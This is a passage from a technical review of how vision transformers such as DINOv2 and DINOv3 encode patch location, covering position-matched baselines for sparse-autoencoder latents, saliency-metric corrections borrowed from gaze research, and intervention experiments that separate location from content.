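Pawlowsky and colleagues also painted sparse labels on single micrographs of battery materials. Segmentations based on DINOv2 missed classes in the centre or at the bottom of the image. Those based on DINOv2 with the denoising layer from Yang and colleagues had similar failures, with more of an up–down bias. Segmentations of a natural image differed little between models. Pawlowsky and colleagues describe the labels as in a sense adversarial, because they were very sparse and spread across the image, and note that more labels placed closer together can improve the results.

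Whether a less positional model is the better choice can depend on what other features the classifier has. When the team compared several networks on these images using tokens alone, self-supervised models such as DINOv2 did better than supervised ones, despite their stronger location signal. The less positional models did better once the classifier also had the standard filters. A plausible explanation is that rich features matter most when the classifier has nothing else, and that the location signal becomes the main difference when the filters already provide much of the useful information.

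Large datasets remove most accidental correlations. Pawlowsky and colleagues trained a linear segmentation probe on DINOv2 tokens for Pascal VOC 2012, a collection of photographs with outlined objects. They then shifted each test image, wrapping whatever left one edge around to the opposite edge, computed the tokens, shifted the tokens back and applied the probe. The mIoU fell only from 0.762 to 0.760, which suggests that the probe had learned to ignore location. Turning the images upside down reduced it to 0.476. But the mIoU dropped almost as far, from 0.757 to 0.482, for a version of DINOv2 with no positional encoding, so it probably dropped because upside-down objects look different.

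They expect positional biases to average away in general when the training set is large enough. This is reasonable for accidental correlations and for objects that can appear almost anywhere, as many in Pascal VOC can, but not for lasting correlations. Sky is at the top of most photographs, so a larger training set only makes the probe's estimate of that tendency more precise. The shifting test would be more revealing for a depth or street-scene probe, where an unchanged score would be real evidence that the probe relies on content.

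### When k-means divides the grid

The k-means algorithm sorts tokens into k groups, keeping the tokens in each group as close as possible to the group's mean. Pawlowsky and colleagues applied it to a micrograph of a eutectic alloy, a fine mixture of two solid phases. Groups based on DINOv2 tokens, with or without the denoising layer, divided the image vertically or radially, although the team expected them to follow the material. Groups from the ALiBi versions of DINOv2 and DINOv3 followed the microstructure evenly across the image. The team selected its examples to show positional splits. On ordinary photographs, the groups were similar for all the models.

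A simple calculation explains why the image matters so much. Suppose location contributes a variance V to the tokens, spread evenly along one direction from left to right, and the difference between two materials contributes a variance U. Dividing the image down the middle leaves each half with a quarter of the location variance, so it removes ¾V. Dividing it by material removes all of U. With two groups, k-means therefore prefers the split by location when

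V > 4U / 3

In a photograph of a dog on grass, U is large and the split separates the dog from the grass. In a uniform micrograph, the materials have similar tokens, so U is small and a location signal no larger than the photograph's can determine the split.

Patches can therefore also cluster by position when the location signal isn't dominant, as long as it exceeds the content differences in that image. Increasing the number of clusters can have the same effect. Once the first clusters have separated a dog from the grass around it, the remaining differences among the grass patches are mostly in location, so further clusters mostly divide the grass by location.

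### The network's own clusters

DINOv2 also learns its own clusters. During training, a projection head on top of the network compares each patch token with about 131,000 learned prototypes, and the network learns to predict the resulting assignments. To test whether these clusters depend on location, Venkataramanan and colleagues ran the frozen model on photographs from Pascal VOC and COCO, assigned each patch to its highest-scoring cluster, and calculated the entropy of the grid locations in each cluster. This measure is like footprint entropy for SAE latents, but it uses patch counts instead of total activation.

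Several DINOv2 clusters had low entropy and responded to a fixed place in the image regardless of what the image showed. Others mixed place and content, such as one cluster for car tires on the left of the image and another for tires on the right. Almost all clusters in Franca, after a final step that projects out location, had higher entropy.

These clusters may help explain why self-supervised models keep a strong location signal, though Venkataramanan and colleagues didn't test this. Part of DINOv2's training hides patches and has the network predict their clusters. The network receives each hidden patch's position, so if the clusters depend on location, they are easy to predict, and training would favor tokens that preserve location.

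Scene layout or a small number of patches can also produce a low score, as with footprint entropy. Cluster size complicates the comparison between models, because larger clusters cover more locations and Franca arranges its clusters differently.

The pair of tire clusters is also ambiguous. A tire at the left end of a car has the car's body to its right, and attention brings that context into the token, so the clusters might separate the two ends of a car instead of the two sides of the image. Photographs with the whole car in the left half would distinguish the two explanations. If the clusters reflect position in the image, both tires should fall into the "left" cluster.

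### Why component pictures can hide location

Papers often illustrate patch tokens by showing their first three principal components as red, green and blue. Patches with similar colours have similar tokens, at least along those three directions. A smooth change of colour across a uniform surface suggests that the tokens encode location. The absence of such a change is weak evidence that they don't, because the picture shows only the three directions with the most variance.

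Scaling the channels before PCA can change which directions have the most variance. Suppose four of DINOv2-S's 384 channels contain the same left-to-right ramp, each with a variance of 25, while 20 other channels separate an object from its background, each with a variance of 1. The ramp's component has a variance of 4 × 25 = 100 and the object's has 20 × 1 = 20, so location dominates a picture of the top three components. Scaling every channel to a variance of 1 reduces the ramp's component to 4 and leaves the object's at 20. If two other content patterns also exceed 4, location disappears from the picture. A linear probe could still predict location as well as before, because its weights can undo the scaling.

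Pawlowsky and colleagues made the same pictures with and without this scaling and found that it weakened the visible location signal, particularly in micrographs. They warn that some choices of scaling could hide a bias that still affects later steps. In their own k-means results, for example, DINOv2's clusters still divided the alloy by location even though they had scaled every channel before clustering.

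Removing the background has a similar effect. Venkataramanan and colleagues visualise Franca and DINOv2 by keeping only the patches with a positive first component, which mostly belong to the foreground, and fitting new components to those. If the remaining object is half as wide as the image, a signal that changes linearly from left to right has only a quarter of the variance it has across the full image. The colours then mostly reflect parts of the object, even if location strongly affects the tokens over the full grid.

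### Identical pixels in different places

Comparing tokens with the same content at different positions tests whether similarity scores measure location. In *Geometry without Position?*, Shi, Birsak and colleagues (2026) cut two overlapping crops from each photograph, so that the shared region contained the same pixels but occupied different columns of the grid. They measured the cosine similarity between the two tokens for each shared part. A network that encoded only the patch's own content would score 1. The table gives some of their results for horizontal offsets of one, two and three steps.

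| Model | Encoding | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | APE | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| DINOv2 | APE | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| DINOv3 | RoPE | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Supervised ViT | APE | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| CLIP | APE | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Segment Anything | APE | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Moving the crop removes a strip of the photograph on one side and adds one on the other, and attention mixes that context into the shared tokens. Shi and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that, because the pixels are identical, any loss of similarity must come from the mismatch in position. The trend across offsets is better evidence of a positional effect than the level of similarity at any one offset. CLIP's similarity is as low as DINOv2's at an offset of one step but hardly changes after that, even though the context around the shared tokens changes by the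 same amount in both models. The steep decline in DINOv2 and DINOv3 fits the strong location signal that coordinate probes find in them, although these models may also be more sensitive to context.

A model can have a location signal even when similarity is high. DINO and Segment Anything stay above 0.95, yet Pawlowsky and colleagues read coordinates from both with an R² above 0.7. One possible reason is that cosine similarity includes the overall mean m. If m accounts for 99% of each token's squared length, two tokens with nothing else in common still have a similarity of 0.99. The offsets are also small, and a positional component that changes smoothly across the image barely differs between neighbouring columns. Subtracting m first and using larger offsets would make the test more sensitive.

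### Similarity between layers

Researchers also compare tokens across layers to see how much a network changes its representation. All blocks add to the same residual stream, so researchers can correlate the tokens at two depths coordinate by coordinate. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* computes these correlations for every pair of layers, once with the full tokens and once with the content residuals c(x, p).

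In DINOv2, the full tokens of early and late layers look fairly similar, and their correlation declines slowly with the distance between layers. The content residuals of the same layers are much less similar. The paper concludes that a persistent positional code causes much of the apparent stability, while the content changes steadily with depth. In a supervised ViT, comparing full tokens and comparing content residuals give nearly the same result. The location signal fades early, and the content residuals remain highly correlated from the first layers to the last.

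A simple case shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose position accounts for 40% of the variance in both an early and a late layer, and the positional parts correlate at 0.9 while the content parts correlate at only 0.2. If position and content are uncorrelated, the correlation between the full tokens is

0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48

This is more than twice the correlation for content. An analyst who saw only the 0.48 might conclude that the later blocks refine the content of the early ones, when most of that content has changed.

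The comparison may overstate the role of position because the content residual leaves out the overall mean m as well as a(p). If a few channels have large averages in every layer, they raise the correlation between full tokens when the calculation pools all channels, and subtracting m lowers it. Some of the difference in DINOv2 could therefore come from m. Comparing the residuals with tokens that have only m subtracted would isolate the part due to position.

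## What is a position-matched baseline, and how is one built?

A position-matched baseline compares patches that show a concept with patches that don't, at the same grid location in different images. Both groups have the same positional component, so that component cannot produce a difference between them by itself. The method works for SAE latents, probes and single channels, and a version from research on human gaze can be used for attribution maps.

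### The procedure

Let z(x, p) be a latent's activation in image x at location p, and let y(x, p) be 1 where the patch shows the concept and 0 elsewhere. The labels can come from hand-drawn outlines, for example by counting a patch as sky if most of its pixels are sky. The comparison then takes four steps:

1. Run the labelled images through the network and record z and y for every patch.
2. At each location, divide the images into the n₁(p) that show the concept there and the n₀(p) that don't. Leave out locations where either group is empty.
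3. Compute the gap D(p), which is the mean activation in the first group minus the mean activation in the second.
4. Average the gaps over locations, using weights w(p) that sum to one:

D = Σ w(p) D(p)

Equal weights give full weight even to locations where the concept is rare and the gap is noisy. If the activation varies equally everywhere, the noise variance of D(p) is proportional to 1/n₁ + 1/n₀, so weights proportional to n₁n₀/(n₁ + n₀) make the average as precise as possible. A location with 600 sky patches and 400 others gets a weight of 240 before scaling, and one with 50 and 950 gets 47.5. With these weights, D equals the within-location part of the covariance between latent and label, divided by the average within-location variance of the label.

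### Two latents that look like sky detectors

Suppose 1,000 patches come from a location near the top of the grid, and 600 of them show sky. Another 1,000 come from a location near the bottom, and 50 of them show sky. Latent A fires on 90% of top patches and 10% of bottom patches, regardless of what they show. Latent B fires on 80% of sky patches and 5% of other patches, wherever they are.

Latent A fires on 540 of the 600 sky patches at the top and 5 of the 50 at the bottom, or 84% of all sky patches (545 of 650). Among the other patches, it fires on 360 of the 400 at the top and 95 of the 950 at the bottom, or 34% overall (455 of 1,350). The 50-point gap comes entirely from layout, because A fires on 90% of top patches and 10% of bottom patches whether or not they contain sky.

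| | Latent A | Latent B |
|---|---|---|
| Fires on sky patches | 84% | 80% |
| Fires on other patches | 34% | 5% |
| Unmatched gap | 50 points | 75 points |
| Gap at the top location | 0 | 75 points |
| Gap at the bottom location | 0 | 75 points |
| Accuracy as a sky detector | 72% | 90% |
| Variance explained by location | 64% | 20.5% |

Latent A activates on slightly more of the sky than latent B does, so an analyst who checked only that figure would prefer A, even though A doesn't detect sky.

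### A null distribution that keeps the layout

Even a latent with no relation to sky will have a small gap by chance. One can estimate how large chance gaps get by shuffling the labels among the images at each location, recomputing D, and repeating this a thousand times or more. Each location keeps its original number of sky patches, so shuffling preserves the scene layout and removes only the link between a patch's label and its own activation. The p-value is (k + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the number of shuffles and k is the number of shuffles whose gap is at least as large as the real one.

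In the example, with equal weights and independent patches, the shuffled gaps have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points for both latents. B's gap of 75 points is far outside this spread. Shuffling the labels over all 2,000 patches regardless of location would give a similar spread around zero, but the unmatched gap would be compared with it, and A's unmatched gap of 50 points would look highly significant. A and sky are associated, but this test would not show that layout causes the association.

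The within-location shuffles can also show how large an unmatched gap to expect from layout alone. When recomputed after each shuffle, the unmatched gap averages 50 points for A, which is all of its gap, and 26 points for B.

Patches are not independent, because a region such as sky usually covers many neighbouring patches in the same image. Shuffling labels separately at each location breaks up these regions and makes the null distribution too narrow. If ten neighbouring locations always shared one label and one activation, shuffling them separately would treat them as ten observations instead of one, and the spread would be about three times too small. Giving each image the whole label map of another image keeps the regions intact and leaves the set of labels at each location unchanged.

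Large dictionaries also need a correction for multiple testing. Among 32,000 latents with no relation to sky, about 1,600 would pass a test at the 5% level by chance. Scaling the latents to equal variance and then recording the largest gap across all of them in each shuffle gives a threshold that accounts for the number of tests.

### What location predicts by itself

A position-only baseline should accompany the matched gap. In the example, the best guess from location alone is "sky" for every top patch and "not sky" for every bottom patch. This guess is right for 600 + 950 of the 2,000 patches, or 77.5%. Latent A does worse, at 72%, and latent B does better, at 90%.

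Gaze researchers treat such a baseline as a minimum. *Measures and Limits of Models of Fixation Selection* (Wilming, Betz and colleagues, 2011) uses the average distribution of where people look, regardless of the image, as a lower bound that every useful model of gaze should beat. Many models don't beat it, and *Deriving an appropriate baseline for describing fixation behaviour* (Clarke and Tatler, 2014) cites an extensive comparison in which only two models did better than a smooth bump in the centre of the image.

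Accuracy is a poor measure within a single location when the concept is rare there. At the bottom of the grid, always answering "not sky" is right 95% of the time, while B is right 94% of the time. B therefore seems useless by accuracy, even though it is 16 times as likely to fire on a sky patch as on a non-sky patch.

Measuring information in bits avoids this problem. Knowing a patch's location lowers the uncertainty about whether it shows sky from 0.91 to 0.63 bits. Also knowing whether B fires lowers it by a further 0.29 bits, while knowing whether A fires does not lower it any further. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar measure for gaze called information gain, which is the number of bits per fixation by which a saliency map predicts gaze better than a centre baseline does.

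### Why the variance share cannot condemn a latent

The share of a latent's variance that location explains is the variance of its average map divided by its total variance. Latent A fires on half of all patches, so its total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Its two location means, 0.9 and 0.1, each differ from 0.5 by 0.4, so the variance between locations is 0.16, or 64% of the total. Latent B fires on 50% of top patches and 8.75% of bottom patches. Its variance between locations is 0.0425 out of a total of 0.2075, or about 20%.

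B's share is well above zero even though B responds only to sky, because sky is more common at the top. A perfect sky detector would have a share of 34%, higher than B's. A latent that fired on 60% of top patches and 40% of bottom patches, regardless of content, would have a share of only 4%. A cutoff on the share could therefore reject the perfect detector and accept the positional latent.

Combining the share with the matched gap gives a better test. If B's firing depends only on sky, its rate at each location should be 5% plus 75 points times the proportion of sky there. This predicts 50% at the top and 8.75% at the bottom, which match B's actual rates, so no effect of location remains. A's matched gap is zero, so its response to sky predicts the same rate everywhere, and the full 64% remains unexplained by sky. The result depends on the labels, however. If they covered only sky, a latent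 that responds to both sky and ceilings could also appear to have an effect of location.

The share is also biased upward in small samples. With n images per location, a latent that does not depend on location has an average share of about 1/n, which is 10% for ten images and 0.1% for a thousand.

### Where the idea comes from

People tend to look at the middle of a picture, whatever it shows, so comparing the places they looked with random places in the same picture cannot alone show whether edges attract the eye. Clarke and Tatler explain that with uniformly random control points, any association reflects both the picture's features and the habit of looking at the centre.

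They describe two ways to build a better baseline from the data. The first, which they trace to Parkhurst and Niebur in 2003, takes the locations where a person looked in one picture and measures the features at the same locations in another, randomly chosen picture. Like a position-matched baseline for patch tokens, it holds location fixed and changes the image. The second, which they trace to work that includes Tatler, Baddeley and Gilchrist in 2005, keeps the same picture and uses the locations where that person looked in other pictures as control points.

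The second approach is the basis of shuffled AUC. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a map scores a randomly chosen place where people looked higher than a randomly chosen control point, with ties counting as half. Ordinary AUC takes its control points from the whole image, while shuffled AUC takes them from places where people looked in other images. *Visual Saliency Prediction and Evaluation across Different Perceptual Tasks* credits this score to Zhang and colleagues (not the group behind AutoRASOR), although the sampling method is older.

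Bylinskii and colleagues compared the two scores on 300 photographs, each viewed by 39 people.

| Map | AUC | Shuffled AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze of infinitely many other viewers (estimated) | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Gaze of one other viewer | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Fixed centre map | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Gaze map from a random other image | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Uniform map | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A fixed centre map predicts gaze almost as well as another person's gaze does when measured by ordinary AUC. Under shuffled AUC, the centre map scores at chance and the other person's gaze predicts clearly better.

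Reporting both baselines is more informative than reporting only one. *Predator gaze captures both human and chimpanzee attention* compares the visual salience of the first place people looked with that of two sets of control points, one uniformly random and the other following the distribution of first fixations across all scenes. The difference between the two baselines shows how much of the apparent effect comes from location.

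### Matching for attribution maps

The simplest correction for an attribution map is to subtract the mean map:

corrected score(x, p) = score(x, p) − mean over images of the score at p

In a classifier that averages its patch tokens and applies a linear layer, subtracting the position-matched baseline exactly removes the positional term that appears in every map. A central patch with average content no longer outscores a corner patch with stronger evidence. If location also multiplies the response to content, so that scores vary more at the centre, the analyst should also divide by the standard deviation at each location.

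For a map of evidence for "airplane", for example, the mean should come from airplane maps computed on images of all kinds. A mean over airplane photographs alone would also reflect where airplanes usually appear, so subtracting it would remove real evidence from the map.

An analyst scoring a map against object outlines can adapt the sampling used in shuffled AUC by taking control patches from places where objects appear in other images. *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (2019) uses shuffled AUC to compare the attention maps of game-playing neural networks with human gaze, taking control points from gaze in other frames. All the models scored above chance, but none was clearly the best.

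The two sky latents show what the metric corrects. If we treat their activations as maps and assume that every image has the same mix of patches as the full set, the AUC for a binary map is (1 + firing rate on sky patches − firing rate on control patches)/2.

| Control patches | Latent A | Latent B |
|---|---|---|
| All non-sky patches in the image | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Patches where other images have sky | 0.50 | 0.67 |
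| The same, without those that show sky in this image | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| Non-sky patches from other images, matched by location | 0.50 | 0.88 |

Shuffled AUC correctly puts A at chance, but it also lowers B's score, because many of the control patches show sky in the current image too. Excluding those patches restores B's score, but it removes more control patches from the top of the image than from the bottom, so the locations no longer match exactly and A rises slightly above chance. Pairing each sky patch with a non-sky patch at the same location in another image scores both latents correctly. However, this requires scores that are comparable between images, and many attribution methods scale each map separately.

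Overlap between the two groups also explains why even infinitely many viewers reach only 0.81 in the gaze data. The ceiling could be lower for attribution maps on ImageNet, where most objects are near the centre. Any shuffled score should be reported with its ceiling.

These corrections can also go too far. Bylinskii and colleagues point out that shuffled AUC penalises a map for including the centre bias, even when people did look at the centre. *Revisiting Saliency Metrics* warns that shuffled AUC can favour maps that lean toward the edges. Kummerer (2018) shows that no single map can do well on all the common gaze metrics, including AUC and shuffled AUC. An attribution map that correctly highlights a centred object faces the same penalty, so a low shuffled score doesn't by itself mean the map is wrong.

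### Limits of matching

A matched baseline allows no comparison at locations where the concept never occurs or always occurs. In the street scenes of *Cars Can't Fly up in the Sky*, road is almost absent from the upper third of the image, so a matched baseline could hardly test a "road" latent there. The baseline should therefore be reported with its coverage, the share of concept patches at locations where a comparison was possible. Patches that show a concept in a rare location can also be unusual in other ways that could affect the latent. For example, the 50 sky patches at the bottom of the grid might come mostly from aerial photographs or reflections in water.

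The matched average also hides real dependence on location. Suppose a latent fires on 80% of sky patches at the top of the grid and on nothing else. Its gap is 80 points at the top and 0 at the bottom, so the equally weighted average is 40, which is true of neither place. Gaps of opposite sign could cancel. A map of D(p) over the grid shows these differences.

A matched gap shows that activation depends on something correlated with the label, which may not be the label itself. For example, a latent that fires on every patch of outdoor photographs would have a positive gap for sky, because all the sky patches come from outdoor photographs and some comparison patches come from indoor ones. Limiting both groups to outdoor photographs would remove that gap. Blue colour and brightness can cause the same problem, and controlling for them requires further labels or measurements.

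Cropping photographs at random, which may seem easier than matching, makes an evaluation less misleading because it moves sky to other parts of the grid and so weakens the scene-layout correlation. If crops changed the share of sky from 60% to 45% at the top and from 5% to 20% at the bottom, latent A's unmatched gap would drop from 50 to 23 points. But A would still fire on 90% of top patches and 10% of bottom ones, because cropping doesn't change the network's positional signal. Crops also change the size of objects and cut away context.

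The last difficulty is that measuring the gap at each location takes many images. Suppose a concept appears in 2% of images at each of 196 locations, and a latent fires on about 20% of patches. A thousand images then give 20 examples of the concept per location, and the gap at any one location has a standard error of about 9 points. Reducing that to 3 points takes about 9,000 images. The average over all locations is much more precise, so a small dataset can be enough to estimate the overall gap but not how it varies by location.

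Pooling neighbouring locations reduces the data needed, but location still varies within each pool, which can leave part of the original bias. Alternatively, the effect of location can be modelled as a smooth function of row and column. Clarke and Tatler took a similar approach to gaze. Because baselines fitted to each participant may be unreliable when there are few fixations, they propose using one Gaussian shape, with a fixed ratio of height to width, across studies.

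### Use in vision SAE research

Published SAE work on vision transformers appears not to use position-matched baselines for concept labels. Han and colleagues observed in 2025 that most methods for explaining latents just show the images or tokens with the highest activation, which involves no comparison group.

Some studies take steps that look like controls for location but aren't. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) trains SAEs on patch tokens from DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, an image-and-text model, and shuffles the tokens before training to reduce correlations caused by location. This changes only the order in which the SAE receives the tokens, so that a training batch isn't full of neighbouring patches. Each token keeps its positional component, and the average error that training minimises stays the same. Despite the similar name, this is not patch shuffling. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft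 Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) subtracts the mean of the training activations, which leaves the positional component in place, as it does in the SAEs of Stevens and colleagues.

*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* comes close to a position-matched baseline mathematically, since it computes a mean token for each location. It suggests computing separate means for semantic classes as future work. Separate means for sky and non-sky patches at each location would be enough for a matched comparison.

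The experimental design of Mannes and colleagues comes closest to a position-matched baseline. They compare position-selective latents with random latents matched on how often and how strongly they fire, which controls for activity but not for location. They also replace the latents' activations at a patch with those from the same patch position in another image. This holds location fixed while the image changes, as a position-matched baseline does, but they measure the effect on the network rather than the latent's response to a labelled concept.

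## Which interventions show whether a feature reads location or content?

Researchers can test whether a feature depends on location by moving a patch's content, or by changing the positional signal while keeping the pixels fixed. A position-matched baseline can only compare patches as they occur in photographs. In four APE models, Mannes and colleagues traced most of the grid-like organisation of early tokens to about 20 SAE latents and found that image classification depends on those latents. The evidence is weaker for late layers and for latents that respond to a combination of content and place.

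### Patch shuffling and the floor

In patch shuffling, each slot p keeps its positional signal but receives the content of a random patch, π(p). A latent that depends only on location keeps its activation at p, while one that depends only on the patch's own content now has the activation at p that it previously had at π(p). The row and column latents in APE models behave like location latents, since their bands stayed in place when the contents moved.

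Mannes and colleagues obtain a floor by shuffling the patches and also removing the positional signal. They do this by setting the position embeddings to zero in an APE model or cancelling every rotation in a RoPE model. The remaining score reflects chance and the measure itself, so the gap between the floor and the score from shuffling alone is the effect of the positional signal. In their four RoPE models, row and column probes scored 7.5–8.1% at the floor, compared with 7.1% for guessing.

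A network can have positional embeddings without organising its tokens by location. Mannes trained small vision transformers with positional embeddings but reshuffled the patches on every pass, so a patch's position in the input sequence no longer corresponded to its place in the image. On shuffled patches, these models' tokens had almost no grid-like organisation, as in models without embeddings.

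### SSDC and the exact-position probe

The rank correlation that Mannes uses to measure this organisation is the spatial similarity–distance correlation (SSDC). Let Sᵢⱼ be the cosine similarity of tokens i and j, and let Dᵢⱼ be the number of rows plus the number of columns between them. Then

SSDC = ρ(Sᵢⱼ, −Dᵢⱼ)

where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation over all pairs of patches, 19,110 of them on a 14 by 14 grid. A value near 0 means that similarity has nothing to do with distance.

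An exact-position probe needs each grid cell to be distinguishable, but it doesn't need neighbouring cells to be similar. Permuting the learned embeddings across the grid left the probe's accuracy at 99.9% or higher in all four APE models, but reduced SSDC to 0.01 or less. An SSDC near zero therefore doesn't mean that the tokens contain no location information.

### Zeroing position-selective latents

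Mannes and colleagues edited the tokens entering block 2, using the 18 to 24 position-selective latents that their screen had found among the 3,840 in each model's SAE. If t̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of token t, zeroing a set of latents gives

t′ = t̂ − Σ zᵢdᵢ

with the sum over the chosen latents. This edit also discards the reconstruction error, t − t̂. In a second version they add the error back, which gives

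t′ = t − Σ zᵢdᵢ

so that only the contribution of the chosen latents changes. The table shows the results for the supervised ViT. SSDC and the probe use shuffled patches, and accuracy is for ordinary ImageNet photographs.

| Edit | SSDC | Exact-position probe (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 100.0 | 81.2 |
| SAE reconstruction only | 0.75 | 100.0 | 79.3 |
| Position-selective latents zeroed | 0.22 | 16.6 | 50.3 |
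| Matched random latents zeroed | 0.76 | 100.0 | 73.9 |
| *With the error added back:* | | | |
| Position-selective latents zeroed | 0.25 | 67.2 | 61.5 |
| Matched random latents zeroed | 0.76 | not reported | 76.6 |
| Latents swapped with the same patch of another image | 0.76 | 99.9 | 80.8 |
| Latents swapped with another patch of the same image | 0.14 | 61.3 | 56.0 |

Zeroing the position-selective latents without the error lowered SSDC to between −0.01 and 0.22 in the four models, and the probe's accuracy to between 6% and 28%. Neither recovered much in later blocks. The two measures fell at different stages as Mannes and colleagues zeroed more latents. In the supervised ViT, the probe's accuracy was 95.9% with four latents zeroed and 60.5% with eight, but most of the drop in SSDC came with the last few. Losing some bands makes certain cells hard to tell apart, but nearby patches remain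 more similar than distant ones until almost every band is gone.

Zeroing only the row latents or only the column latents reduced R² for that axis from at least 0.97 to between 0.13 and 0.71. Information about the other axis stayed nearly intact, with R² at 0.92 or higher.

The comparison with random latents is fair only if they are about as active as the position-selective ones. The median latent fires on less than 0.5% of tokens. Even at 0.5%, twenty latents would average only 0.1 active latents per token, while twenty position-selective latents, each firing on 14–31% of tokens, average three to six. Zeroing an ordinary random set therefore leaves most tokens unchanged, and almost any set of frequently active latents would look important by comparison.

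Mannes and colleagues matched the random latents to the position-selective ones on firing rate and activation size. In the supervised ViT, zeroing matched latents lowered accuracy by 5.4 points more than reconstruction alone did, while zeroing unmatched ones lowered it by 0.4 points more. Removing active latents therefore reduces accuracy for reasons unrelated to location. Even so, with the reconstruction error added back, zeroing the position-selective latents lowered accuracy by 14 to 19 points more than zeroing matched ones in the three models with a classifier.

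Adding the SAEs' reconstruction error back raised the probe's accuracy to 57–93% across the four models, while SSDC stayed at 0.25 or below. Much of the location information is therefore in the 11–14% of the variance that the SAEs fail to reconstruct. Even without the error, the probe scored well above the 0.5% expected by chance, so some location information is also in latents outside the screened set, and zeroing every latent labelled "positional" would not remove it all from a token.

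### Swapping latents between patches

Zeroing changes how active the latents are as well as the location they indicate. A swap keeps natural activation values and changes only which patch they belong to. With the error added back, the edited token at location p is

t′(p) = t(p) + Σ [zᵢ(source) − zᵢ(p)] dᵢ

where the source is either the same location in another image or a different location in the same image.

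Swapping with the same location in another image lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 points. Swapping within the image lowered it by a further 24.8 points in the supervised ViT, 24.2 in AugReg and 31.4 in the sharpness-aware model. The supervised ViT correctly classified 54 of the first 64 test photographs. It got all 54 right after the swap between images, but only 35 after the swap within the image. In one case its prediction changed from a coffee pot to a water jug, although the pixels were unchanged.

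Both swaps transfer natural activation values, so unusual activation strength cannot explain the difference in accuracy. Mannes and colleagues also chose the latents by where they fire on the grid rather than by their effect on the output, so the effect on classification is independent evidence that the network uses them.

The same team transferred a whole layer's output instead of a few latents. They ran the supervised ViT on each image in normal and shuffled order, and copied the output of the first block's MLP from the normal run into the shuffled one. A few blocks later, SSDC was 0.715. It was 0.732 when the copied output came from a different photograph, but only 0.260 when they scrambled the positions in the copied output.

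They conclude that the copied output restores location, not image content. But the content of a different photograph could also supply some spatial order, because neighbouring patches look alike in almost any photograph. Copying the output averaged over many images gives better evidence, because averaging mostly cancels the content of individual images. The averaged output still produced an SSDC of 0.56.

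### Editing rotations in RoPE models

SAE edits are unreliable in RoPE models partly because the SAE's reconstruction alone can noticeably change SSDC, so a useful edit has to change it much more. In DINOv3, zeroing the 22 most position-selective latents lowered SSDC only from 0.948 to 0.863, well short of the 30% drop that Mannes and colleagues had set in advance as the threshold for a usable edit. Their screen favours narrow bands, so it may have missed broader latents. RoPE also supplies the positional signal again in every block, so later blocks can replace what an edit removes.

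The rotations offer a more exact target. Each plane of a query or key rotates by an angle θ:

(u, v) → (u cos θ − v sin θ, u sin θ + v cos θ)

Setting the cosine to 1 and the sine to 0 leaves (u, v) unchanged, which removes that plane's positional signal without affecting the learned weights. A researcher can do this for the row planes, the column planes, a range of blocks or a single attention head.

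In a Base-size RoPE classifier, removing the row rotations lowered a row probe's accuracy at block 4 from 65.5% to 7.8%, while a column probe's accuracy went from 62.6% to 63.4%. Removing the column rotations had the reverse effect. The other three RoPE models showed the same pattern, with accuracy on the untouched axis staying within 7 points of normal.

Removing 16 randomly chosen planes in the same classifier left both probes at about 40% but lowered SSDC to 0.05, compared with 0.16 for removing the row planes. The random removal lowered SSDC more even though it left row information that removing the row planes had eliminated, so SSDC is a poor measure of how much location information is left.

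To test whether later blocks can rebuild location, Mannes and colleagues turned off the rotations in blocks 0 to 5 and restored them from block 6 on. They scaled SSDC between the floor and the intact model:

normalised SSDC = (observed − floor) / (intact − floor)

By block 11 it had recovered to 0.50–0.71 in the four models. Most of the heads that contributed most to the recovery mainly restored either row or column accuracy. In the Base-size classifier, keeping the top head's rotations off lowered row accuracy by 5.2 points and column accuracy by 0.1 points.

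Location that a probe can read isn't always enough for the classifier. In a model that uses both APE and RoPE, turning off the rotations cut ImageNet accuracy from 80.5% to 37.4%, even though an exact-position probe at block 4 scored 88.6%, compared with 85.1% for the intact model. The tokens still contained location from the embeddings, but this could not replace the rotations in attention.

Rotation edits could also test individual latents. If a latent depends on the row, removing the row rotations should erase its top-to-bottom variation. The SAE would then be encoding tokens unlike those it was trained on, so the test should include a latent that isn't position-selective as a control.

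### Edits that create unnatural activations

Shuffled images are very unlike the photographs used in training. When Mannes and colleagues permuted the supervised ViT's position embeddings across the grid, its accuracy fell to 28.5%. This mismatches content and position embeddings in the same way as shuffling the patches, so the drop indicates how poorly the network handles shuffled images. The problem is worst in late blocks, whose latents often respond to whole objects that shuffling breaks up.

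Edits to activations have a similar problem. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that three common kinds of intervention, including replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, shift activations away from their natural distribution. They illustrate the problem with points in a disc of radius r. Combining the x-coordinate of the rightmost point with the y-coordinate of the topmost point gives a point √2 r from the centre, outside the disc.

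Such a shift is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but misleading if it activates pathways that are normally inactive, because the output can then change as predicted but for the wrong reason. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that real networks provide no ground truth for telling which interventions succeed for the right reason.

This objection applies to the swap within an image, because the swapped latents indicate one location while the rest of the token still contains information about another. A swap with the same location in another image doesn't create this conflict, so it can't be used to measure the conflict's effect. Zeroing doesn't create it either, and the loss from the swap within an image was 3 to 16 points larger than the loss from zeroing in the three classifiers. Even if the conflict explained that whole difference, it would account for less than half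 of the loss from the swap in two of them.

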